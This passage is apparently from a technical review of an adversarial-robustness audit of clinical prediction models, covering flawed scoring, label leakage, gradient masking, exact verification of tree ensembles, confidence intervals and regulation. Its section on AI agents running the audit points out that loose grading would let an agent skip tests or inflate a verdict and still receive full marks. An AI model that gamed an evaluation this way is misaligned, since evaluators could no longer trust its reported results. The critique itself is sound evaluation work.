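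### Where the points come from

Multiplying the change in each component by that component's weight shows how many SPS points the change contributes. The next table compares each defended model with the logistic regression on the same data. The totals use unrounded figures.

| Data | Model | Gradient-sign | Membership | Calibration | Boundary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDBC | Random forest | +18.1 | +0.2 | −4.5 | +0.5 | +14.4 |
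| WDBC | XGBoost | +34.9 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | +33.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | Random forest | −15.5 | +0.9 | +15.0 | +3.7 | +4.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | XGBoost | +8.2 | +0.9 | +8.9 | +4.2 | +22.1 |

All of XGBoost's gain on WDBC comes from the gradient-sign test, and the other three components together lower its score by 1.3 points. Its "production" verdict also depends on that test. With the random forest's gradient-sign score of 0.521, XGBoost would have an SPS of about 74.

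On MIMIC-IV, the gain is spread over all four components. The largest part is calibration, which adversarial training is not designed to improve.

The forest's small gain on MIMIC-IV combines two large changes in opposite directions. Its AUROC falls by 0.676 under the attack, almost three times as much as the logistic regression's, but better calibration makes up for nearly all of the lost points. A hospital that looked only at the SPS would think the forest slightly more secure.

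### One defence for each kind of model

For each dataset, the audit includes three of the nine possible combinations of three kinds of model and three levels of defence. It doesn't include XGBoost without adversarial training or logistic regression with it. A difference in scores could therefore come from the defence, the kind of model, or both.

This problem is serious in the gradient-sign test because the surrogate is a logistic regression. Its gradients should be nearly right for another logistic regression but may be badly wrong for trees, so a tree model could score higher without any defence. The forests' defence, Platt scaling, leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't explain the 18.1 points that the WDBC forest gains or the 15.5 that the MIMIC-IV forest loses. Those differences must come from the forests themselves or from how well the surrogate matches them.

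Eniolade also credits Platt scaling with a dramatic improvement in calibration on MIMIC-IV, where the ECE is 0.335 for the logistic regression and 0.021 for the forest. These figures again come from two different models. Measuring the forest's ECE before and after Platt scaling would show the effect of the scaling.

An ECE of 0.335 is suspicious in itself. In an ordinary logistic regression, the average predicted risk for the training patients equals the share who died. If the test patients are similar, the ECE can't be more than about twice that share, because the gap in any risk band is at most the sum of the predicted and observed risks. At the WiDS death rate of 9%, the limit would be 0.18. An ECE of 0.335 would require a death rate of at least 17%, or a model that systematically overestimates risk.

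Class weighting is the most likely explanation. This common option for rare outcomes makes each death count more during training, as if half of the patients had died. If 10% of patients die, it turns a predicted risk of 10% into one of 50%. This is an inference, because Eniolade mentions only the default penalty on model weights. The training script for the MIMIC-IV models should show whether class weighting was used.

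If the logistic regression, which has no defence against attacks, had matched the forest's ECE, its SPS would have been 70.6 instead of 55.6. It would have earned a "conditional" verdict and beaten the forest by 11 points.

### An AUROC far below chance

Eniolade writes that a model whose AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the level of random guessing, scores near 0 on the gradient-sign test, but the formula gives it 0.5. If the same model scored perfectly on the other three tests, its SPS would be 82.5 and its verdict would be "production", even though an attacker could make its ranking useless.

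The logistic regression's score of 0.004 on WDBC therefore means that it did worse than guessing under attack. Its AUROC fell by 0.996, from almost 1 to almost 0, so it ranked nearly every benign tumor above nearly every malignant one. This can happen because the attack uses the true labels to push the two classes in opposite directions. The forest's score of 0.521 corresponds to guessing, since its AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.51 and 0.52, yet its verdict is "conditional".

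The logistic regression probably collapsed because the budget was in raw units, where 0.15 amounts to about 11 standard deviations of mean smoothness. Eniolade gives a similar reason for the logistic regression's much better score on MIMIC-IV (0.767), where the budget is only 0.05 standard deviations.

The attack budget can't explain why the MIMIC-IV forest did so much worse than the logistic regression, because both faced the same one. If anything, a logistic regression surrogate should have been more effective against the logistic regression. The forest may have done worse because its predicted risk changes in jumps. A small edit can cross cutoffs in many of the 100 trees at once, and most ICU patients have low, closely spaced risks, so small jumps can reorder many of them. Chance may also contribute, as 100 test records would include only about nine deaths at the WiDS rate, but it is unlikely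 to account for a gap of 0.44.

Even the logistic regression's drop of 0.233 looks too large for such a small budget. The attack narrows the gap in log-odds between a patient who died and one who survived by $2\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is $0.1\|w\|_1$ here. If the eight features are uncorrelated, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about $\|w\|_2$, and $\|w\|_1$ is at most $\sqrt8$ times that. The gap then shrinks by at most 0.28 standard deviations of the log-odds, or 0.2 standard deviations of the difference in log-odds between two random patients. If the log-odds are also bell-shaped, this lowers the AUROC by at most 0.08.

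Correlations between vital signs could raise the limit, but probably not threefold. Recording errors might explain the rest, because a few wildly wrong values can inflate a standard deviation. If one heart rate in every thousand were entered as 2,000, the standard deviation would rise from 18 to about 63 beats/min, and a budget of 0.05 standard deviations would allow a change of 3.1 beats/min instead of 0.9. This is a guess that Eniolade could confirm or rule out by publishing each feature's standard deviation in clinical units.

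### Boundary walks that ran out of steps

The logistic regression on WDBC scores 0.004 on the gradient-sign attack, almost the worst possible, and 0.974 on the boundary attack, almost the best possible. Raw units could explain both scores. In raw units, the gradient-sign budget is enormous for smoothness, but the boundary walk is very short. Most of the raw distance between two patients is a difference in area, and 100 steps cover only 5 units of it.

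Judging by the scores, nearly every walk on WDBC probably reached the limit. The forest's score of 1.000 means that its 50 walks fell at most two or three steps short in total. The logistic regression's walks fell about 130 steps short in total, which would happen if 48 of them reached the limit and the other two ended after 35 steps each.

The method could also mean that each step covers 5% of the way to the target. A walk would then reach the target after 20 steps, and a model that classifies nearly every biopsy correctly would score at most about 0.2. The reported scores are higher, which rules out this reading. It is still an inference that raw units caused the high scores, but the agents' instructions support this, because they apply a step of 0.05 to the data file without rescaling it.

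On MIMIC-IV, the features are in standard deviations and the scores are more informative. The logistic regression's score of 0.232 corresponds to an average walk of 23 steps, or about 1.2 standard deviations. The average was 2.1 standard deviations for the forest and 2.2 for XGBoost. These averages are hard to interpret because they include walks that reached the limit. XGBoost's average of 44 steps could come from 50 walks of about that length, or from 20 that never crossed the boundary and 30 that crossed it after seven steps.

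XGBoost's longer walks may also have little to do with adversarial training. If class weighting raised the logistic regression's predicted risks, many patients would be close to its 0.5 threshold, and short walks would cross it. The forest and XGBoost are better calibrated, so they should rarely predict a risk above 0.5 when deaths are uncommon. A walk from a survivor toward a patient who died would then often end at a record the model also classifies as a survivor.

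### A privacy test with the wrong comparison group

All six models score between 0.965 and 1.000 on membership inference, so the attack never guessed correctly more than 52% of the time. The test may have been unable to find a leak, so these scores are not strong evidence of privacy.

The attack should compare patients from the training data with patients the model has never seen. Instead, the instructions say to split the training data into a shadow pool (80%) and a test pool (20%) and take the "non-members" from the test pool. Eniolade reports about 91 non-members for WDBC, which is 20% of the 455 training biopsies. Unless Eniolade left those biopsies out when training the audited models, the attack compared training patients with other training patients. Even a model that had memorized every record would then get a score near 1.

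The separate test set would have supplied genuine non-members. The membership inference tool that MichaelEnny describes requires non-members to be records that were not in training, such as those in a held-out test set.

If the comparison group is wrong, each model receives 24 or 25 points that don't measure its privacy. On WDBC, the boundary walk adds another 19 to 20 points, probably more because of units than robustness. About 44 of the 100 points would then be almost the same for any accurate model.

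### Three readings of a perfect score

XGBoost scores 1.000 on the gradient-sign test for both datasets. Eniolade suggests that adversarial training may have made the model resistant, or that the surrogate may never have found a direction that affected XGBoost's predictions, which would make the edits little more than noise. Eniolade says the evaluation can't distinguish between these explanations, but elsewhere takes the perfect scores as confirmation that the defence works against this attack.

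Tree models can look robust because an attack changes the inputs in poorly chosen directions, as happened with XGBoost in the phishing tests by Rajhans and Khawarey. But the same kind of surrogate worked well against Eniolade's forests, reducing one to guessing on WDBC and damaging the other even more on MIMIC-IV. A forest and XGBoost trained on the same patients should rely on many of the same measurements, so it would be odd if the surrogate's edits harmed one but were only noise to the other.

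Label leakage is a third explanation, and one that Eniolade doesn't discuss. On WDBC, the raw budget moves smoothness so far that two splits could reveal the label of every attacked record. The MIMIC-IV budget is much smaller, but there the sex column could give the label away. The attack formula in the instructions changes every feature, including sex. Suppose that standardized sex is −1 for women and 1 for men, and that the surrogate gives it a positive weight:

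| Records | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Died, attacked | −1.05 | 0.95 |
| Survived, attacked | −0.95 | 1.05 |

The four attacked values never appear in unchanged records, and each appears with only one outcome. Five cutoffs on this column are enough to identify every attacked record and determine whether the patient died. XGBoost could easily learn this if the attack used in training changed the column in the same way.

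The score of exactly 1.000 on MIMIC-IV is another clue. Eight vital signs and demographic features can't predict death perfectly, so the clean AUROC must have been well below 1. With nine deaths among 100 patients, there are 819 pairs to rank, and a score that rounds to 1.000 means the attack caused no net loss of correctly ranked pairs. A resistant model would normally lose a few. The score is easier to explain if the AUROC stayed the same or rose, since the score's components are capped at 1. Leakage would raise the AUROC more reliably than random noise, which might raise it by luck.

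This does not prove leakage, and real resistance may explain part of the result, but the published figures fit leakage at least as well. Eniolade suggests that future versions report the surrogate's own AUROC, which would help detect a poor surrogate but not leakage. The audited model's AUROC under attack would be more useful for detecting leakage, because a value far above its clean AUROC would be hard to explain any other way.

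### AI agents that ran the audit

Eniolade mainly asks whether AI agents can carry out such an audit by themselves. The task follows a standard format from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Each agent received a model file, the patient data and instructions with the formulas and pseudocode for the tests, but no working code. It could run commands in a sealed environment for up to 40 turns and had to save its scores in a file.

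Three language models attempted each of the six audits three times, for a total of 54 runs:

| Agent | Runs with full marks | Average turns | Input tokens per run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | 34,000 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | 79,000 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | 169,000 | $27 |

GPT-4o ended five runs without saving a file and saved an empty file in another. In its remaining failure, all four components were close to the reference values, but it combined them incorrectly and reported an SPS of 34.84 instead of 56.84. Eniolade gives a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 80% for GPT-4o's completion rate. The test used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its failures are also a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

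Full marks required an SPS within 5 points of the reference and each component within 0.10. These tolerances are generous for some of the tests. An agent that skipped membership inference and reported 1.000 would have passed that component for all six models, and the same guess would have passed the boundary component for all three WDBC models. Eniolade points out that a report of 0.104 would also have passed for the WDBC logistic regression, whose true gradient-sign score is 0.004.

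The grading formula doesn't check the verdict either. XGBoost's reference SPS on MIMIC-IV is 77.71, so an agent could report 81, change the verdict from "conditional" to "production", and still get full marks.

Each model's SPS was the same in all three of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, but Claude set the random seed to 42 every time, which was also the seed in Eniolade's reference solution. Repeating the calculation with one seed does not show how much the scores would vary with other samples of patients.

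The successful runs make a simple programming mistake in the reference scores unlikely, because two different language models wrote their own code and obtained nearly the same numbers as Eniolade. But the reference scores come from the same specification that the agents received. An agent that follows it correctly will walk 5 raw units across the WDBC data, draw its non-members from the training set, and attack XGBoost through a logistic regression. Even perfect agreement would not show that the specification measures the right thing.

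Eniolade argues that agents could let small hospitals run an audit without hiring a specialist, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 25 minutes for all six models. This saves programming time, but a hospital would still need someone to choose a clinically sensible budget, keep the comparison groups separate and recognize an implausible result. Eniolade proposes a harder version of the task, in which agents would receive only the security objectives and choose the attacks themselves. This would better test whether an agent can take over those decisions, if the grading also covered its choices.

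## Checking whether a measured gain is real

The perfect scores of the two hardened XGBoost models in Eniolade's audit could reflect real resistance, a poor surrogate or label leakage. A tester can tell these explanations apart by attacking the same models in other ways, starting with the attacks that take the least effort.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model look robust by hiding useful gradients from the attack, but the model's errors remain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes. A step in the calculation, such as rounding, may have no usable gradient. The model may add randomness, which makes each computed gradient partly noise. Or the calculation may be so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes as it is computed backward through the steps.

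Suppose a small neural network rounds heart rate to the nearest 10 before using it. A patient's rate of 94 becomes 90, and the gradient with respect to heart rate is zero because a tiny change in the rate doesn't affect the rounded value. A gradient-sign attack therefore doesn't change heart rate. But raising the rate by one beat, to 95, changes the rounded value to 100. The rounding improves the model's score under the attack while making this patient easier to misclassify.

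Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of image classifiers for ballots, found that overconfident networks had gradients of exactly zero because of the rounding problem described earlier. A modified loss function fixed this. A network trained on data as easy to classify as WDBC could have the same problem.

### Cheap checks on the model

The first check is to raise ε until the model fails. With no limit on the edits, an attack can turn the record of a patient who died into a survivor's record, so its success rate should climb to 100%. Athalye and colleagues treat a curve that levels off below that as a sign of a failing attack. On clinical data, a working attack may also level off below 100% if it can't change age or sex, and no attack can change the prediction of a model that predicts death for everyone. The tester can look for a real patient whom the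 model puts in the other class, copy in the attacked patient's age and sex, and confirm that the model still predicts that class. If this record lies within the budget and the attack found no way to change the prediction, the attack has missed an error.

The next check compares the attack with random noise of the same size. In a logistic regression with $d$ equally important features, moving every feature by ε in the worst direction shifts the log-odds about $\sqrt d$ times as far as moving each one up or down at random, or 2.8 times for eight features and 5.5 times for 30. If noise does as much damage as the attack, the attack has no useful direction or the code has a fault. For a model with six changeable vital signs, a stronger check is to try all 64 ways of moving all six by the full ε, which takes 6,400 predictions for 100 patients. With trees, a smaller change can occasionally do more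 harm than a full one, so this check can still miss errors.

An iterated attack such as PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as a single-step attack such as FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey found the opposite with a small neural network on the UNSW-NB15 traffic data. Averaged over budgets up to 0.3 standard deviations, its accuracy was 71.3% under FGSM and 76.1% under PGD with ten steps of 0.01. The more likely cause is that the steps were too short, since ten of them cover only a third of the largest budget, though Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the result to the repeated projection back into the budget. With steps of 0.05, ten of which can cover the whole budget, accuracy fell to 67.9%, below the FGSM figure. The steps may also have been too short in *TabAttackBench*.

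If an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, the gradients are misleading. Rajhans and Khawarey found such a gap on XGBoost between ZOO, which estimates gradients, and Square Attack, which uses random search. The gap was consistent across five random seeds, averaging between 53 and 58 percentage points on each of the four datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to only part of its evidence. It concludes that kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new record with the training records, are more robust than neural networks. For images, the study runs a gradient-free attack to look for masking. For the three tabular datasets, its overview lists only one attack, which keeps the altered records valid. The conclusion is therefore better supported for images than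 for tables.

If the attack needs a surrogate, the tester should try several and check how well each agrees with the target on altered records as well as original ones. A gain that appears only against a linear surrogate is suspect. A standard surrogate attack on trees also doesn't run the trees until the end, which may weaken it. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a network with a rounding step, they ran the real network forwards and replaced the step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Using the approximation in both directions made the attack useless or many times weaker. For trees, it would be better to query them after each step of the attack and keep only the steps that worsen their prediction.

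Evaluators should combine results from several attacks patient by patient. Suppose three attacks each fool the model on 20 of 100 patients. The average and the worst result are both 20%, but if the attacks succeed on different patients, 60 are vulnerable. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that reports a worst-case score beside the average, which is a step in this direction. AURORA also gives less weight to attacks that make large changes. At twice its distance threshold the weight is 0.1, so a model fooled by every record at that distance would have an adjusted error rate of only 10%. The threshold is the sum of the numerical features' medians, so it depends on their units and is harder to interpret than limits fixed in advance.

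### Attacks designed against the defence

A defence can pass all the standard attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks built to get around the masking reduced accuracy to 0% on four of them, 5% and 9% on two more, and 55% on the seventh. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that showed no masking, kept 47% accuracy.

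Researchers responded by testing their defences with custom attacks, but these tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 further defences, nearly all of which had already been tested this way. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence. Others maximized a loss that did not reliably indicate whether an attack would succeed, so even a perfect search could have failed. Several papers combined a new defence with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack used in training was too weak.

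Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate these attacks, because each needs tuning to the defence. AI agents that write and revise attack code came later and may now be able to do some of the tuning. They could not do so in Eniolade's audit, because the instructions fixed every attack in advance.

For clinical models, the custom attack follows from the defence:

- **Adversarial training through a surrogate:** attack the finished model through a different surrogate, and swap the two classes' shifts to test for label leakage.
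- **Range and consistency checks:** run the checks inside the attack, so that it searches only among records that pass.
- **Random noise at prediction time:** average the gradient, or the risk score, over many noisy copies before each step.
- **Rounding or banding of values:** test the values on either side of each cutoff within the budget.

A real gain should carry over to attacks that the training didn't use. Rajhans and Khawarey added records altered by Square Attack to the training data for XGBoost. On UNSW-NB15, average accuracy rose by 7.5 percentage points under Square Attack, 4.5 under ZOO and 8.1 under HopSkipJump, which suggests a general improvement. On the phishing data, it rose from 37% to 76% under Square Attack but fell from 98% to 93% under ZOO. The retrained model may give ZOO a more useful signal, so the fall isn't necessarily a loss of robustness. But none of these attacks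 targeted the defence, so the 76% could still be too high. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) warns in its survey of defences that adversarial training doesn't transfer to other kinds of attack, so a model hardened against small edits to every field needs a separate test with large edits to a few.

### Exact answers for tree models

Tree models allow a check that no surrogate attack can match. All that matters about a record is which side of each cutoff it falls on, so there are finitely many cases. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use this to compute the smallest change that flips a prediction. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimization in which some variables must be 0 or 1:

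1. A 0/1 variable stands for the answer to each question in the trees, such as "is the heart rate below 92?"
2. Constraints keep the answers consistent. A heart rate below 92 is also below 99.
3. Each tree must end at exactly one of its final scores, the one to which the answers lead.
4. The total score must fall on the other side of the threshold.
5. Among all the cases that satisfy these constraints, the solver finds the one closest to the patient's record.

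Further constraints can force a category to have exactly one value. Here is an invented model with three small trees, which predicts death when the scores add up to more than zero:

| Tree | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart rate above 99? | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Heart rate below 92? | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | Systolic pressure below 104? | +0.4 | −0.3 |

A patient with a heart rate of 95 and a systolic pressure of 110 scores −1.0, so the model predicts survival. If each value can change by up to 5, the highest score any single record can reach is −0.1, so the prediction stays the same. Adding up each tree's worst score gives 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8, enough for a false alarm, but no record can reach that total because it would need a heart rate both above 99 and below 92. The smallest edit that changes the prediction lowers the pressure by just over 6 and the heart rate by just over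 3.

The exact calculation can take exponentially longer as the model grows. The team that developed worst-case splits computes a guaranteed lower bound instead (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*). Their method combines trees in small groups, discards the impossible combinations within each group, and adds up the groups' worst scores. In the example, trees 1 and 2 together can contribute at most 0.2, and tree 3 contributes −0.3. The total is negative, which proves that the patient is safe.

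They tested boosted trees on two medical datasets, one of them apparently the older Wisconsin breast cancer data. The figures are average L∞ distances, as fractions of each feature's range:

| Data | Training | Shortest edit found by an attack | Exact smallest edit | Guaranteed lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Ordinary | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Breast cancer | Worst-case splits | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.399 |
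| Diabetes | Ordinary | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| Diabetes | Worst-case splits | 0.137 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The gains from robust training are real for these models, because the guaranteed distance at least roughly doubles. The attack overstated the distance by 31% for the ordinary Diabetes model and about fivefold on a large particle-physics dataset.

The exact calculation took less than a tenth of a second per record on the two medical datasets, but over an hour on the particle-physics data. Hardened models can be especially slow to check. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver had not finished after a day on theirs, so they reported the smallest edit found in an hour, which is only an upper bound on the true minimum. A tester should list patients whose search doesn't finish as undecided. If 70 of 100 patients are provably safe, 20 are vulnerable and 10 are undecided, robust accuracy is between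 70% and 80%.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver proves the program has no solution, no adversarial record exists within the budget. A failed attack on a surrogate model can't establish this. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors of malicious network traffic. At the largest budget, a random forest and XGBoost still detected over 99% of altered attacks under a search that queried them directly. An exact solver then found 55 successful evasions and left 49 cases undecided, which supports the claim that the trees are robust within the permitted edits. The study tentatively attributes this robustness to the trees' reliance on features that the attacker was not allowed to change. If so, the result depends on that restriction being realistic.

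A small change to the program would show whether Eniolade's XGBoost models are robust. The edit limits become constraints, and the solver finds the lowest score each patient who died can reach and the highest each survivor can reach. The AUROC calculated from those scores is the true worst case, because the attack changes each patient's record separately. If it is close to the clean AUROC, the models are robust within those limits. If it is far lower, the surrogate attack missed most of the possible damage. The tester should run the same calculation on XGBoost without adversarial training to find out how much of any robustness comes from the defence.

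### How much 100 patients can show

An AUROC from a small test set is imprecise, especially when few patients died. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula estimates its standard error from the AUROC $A$, the number of deaths $n_1$ and the number of survivors $n_0$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_0-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_0 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For 100 patients, 10 deaths and an AUROC of 0.70, $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_0$ is 0.576. The numerator is 0.21 + 0.44 + 7.70 = 8.34, and dividing by 900 and taking the square root gives 0.096. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.89, or from almost useless to very good. With all 12,395 patients in Eniolade's MIMIC-IV test set and the same share of deaths, the standard error would be 0.009. A gradient-sign attack on that many records is still quick, so there is little reason to use only 100.

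The AUROC drop has a different standard error because both values come from the same patients. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy cases, both AUROCs are too high, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$SE_{\text{drop}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1 SE_2}$$

The standard error of the drop depends on $r$, the correlation between the two estimates. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, the standard error of the drop is 0.14 when $r$ is 0 but 0.045 when $r$ is 0.9. Treating the two results as independent can therefore hide a real drop.

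Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for the drop without estimating $r$. The analyst draws patients at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping each patient's risks before and after the attack together, and then recalculates the drop. After 2,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. To judge a defence, the analyst also keeps each patient's risks from both models together and bootstraps the difference between the models' drops. If a patient has several ICU stays, they should all be drawn together.

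The bootstrap doesn't help when the attack changes no predictions, because every resample gives a drop of zero. If none of 100 patients changes predicted class, the true rate could still be about 3%. Bootstrap intervals are also rough when the data include only ten deaths. They don't cover the effect of retraining the model or rerunning a random attack, so the tester should repeat both with several seeds.

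Some published intervals show how consistently one model beats another across datasets, but not how the two compare on one hospital's patients. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, compares TabICL with XGBoost under eight manipulations of the data and bootstraps the differences over 24 datasets. TabICL also scored 0.026 higher before any manipulation, so most of its 0.035 lead under one of them was already there.

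### What AUROC leaves out

Even a precisely measured drop in AUROC can fail to reflect the harm to patients, because a hospital acts when a score crosses a threshold. In the next example, survivors' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of patients who died have the same standard deviation but a mean of 1.5. The alarm sounds for scores above 0.85.

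| Attack | AUROC | Missed deaths per 100 deaths | False alarms per 100 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 26 | 20 |
| Lowers every score by 0.5 | 0.86 | 44 | 9 |
| Lowers the scores of patients who died by 0.3 | 0.80 | 36 | 20 |
| Also raises survivors' scores by 0.3 | 0.74 | 36 | 29 |

The attack that causes the most missed deaths doesn't change AUROC. A tester should therefore set the threshold on unaltered validation records, keep it fixed, and count false alarms and missed cancers or deaths before and after the attack. Adjusting the threshold after the attack would use information that the hospital doesn't have.

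Calibration under attack matters when clinicians use the predicted risk itself, for example when talking to a family. An attack that lowers a patient's log-odds by 0.5 changes a predicted risk of 20% to 13%, which may not cross any decision threshold. The tester can report the expected calibration error on both the original and attacked records.

Results by patient group can reveal harm that doesn't show in the overall figure. If older patients' predicted risks lie closer to the threshold, the same edit will change more of their predictions. In the scenarios in Abtahi's paper on data poisoning, errors concentrated in one demographic group go unnoticed for months or years because they resemble existing health disparities. An attack on incoming records could be missed for the same reason. The tester should choose the groups beforehand and report the number of deaths in each, because in a group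 with five deaths, one more missed death changes the miss rate by 20 percentage points.

### A minimum report

A report on a defended model should contain at least:

- the data, the model, and the number of patients and outcomes in the test set, with confirmation that neither training nor tuning used them;
- the attacker's goal, access and permitted edits, with each limit in clinical units;
- every attack, with its settings, queries, random seeds and share of infeasible records;
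- results at several budgets, including zero, beside random noise of the same size;
- the surrogates and their agreement with the target, if the attack used any;
- the attack designed against the defence, and an exact or guaranteed bound for tree models where the calculation is practical;
- the same kind of model without the defence, under the same attacks;
- AUROC, missed cases, false alarms and calibration before and after the attack, with confidence intervals and results by group;
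- the share of patients for whom at least one attack succeeded.

### What regulators ask for

Abtahi writes that adversarial robustness testing is rarely required by regulators or in clinical validation. The main official texts mention the threat but let the manufacturer choose the test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers device security in its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, revised in 2025. The FDA asks manufacturers for a threat model, a security risk assessment and reports of security testing, including tests with malformed or unexpected inputs. Such tests can easily miss an adversarial record, because it is well formed and looks ordinary. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific and lists model evasion, in which someone alters an input to cause a wrong classification, among the threats manufacturers should consider. Both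 documents give recommendations, and neither sets an ε or a passing score.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will legally require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which the article calls "adversarial examples". It doesn't prescribe particular attacks or budgets. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency triage of patients, and the later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment.

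The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences, in 2025. It sets no legal requirements, but it gives manufacturers and regulators a shared vocabulary. It divides attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and classifies them by what the attacker knows and can change. Gradient-sign and decision-boundary attacks are evasion attacks, and membership inference is a privacy attack. A manufacturer could use these categories to describe its threat model to the FDA or an EU assessor, but would still have to justify its perturbation budget and choice of attacks.
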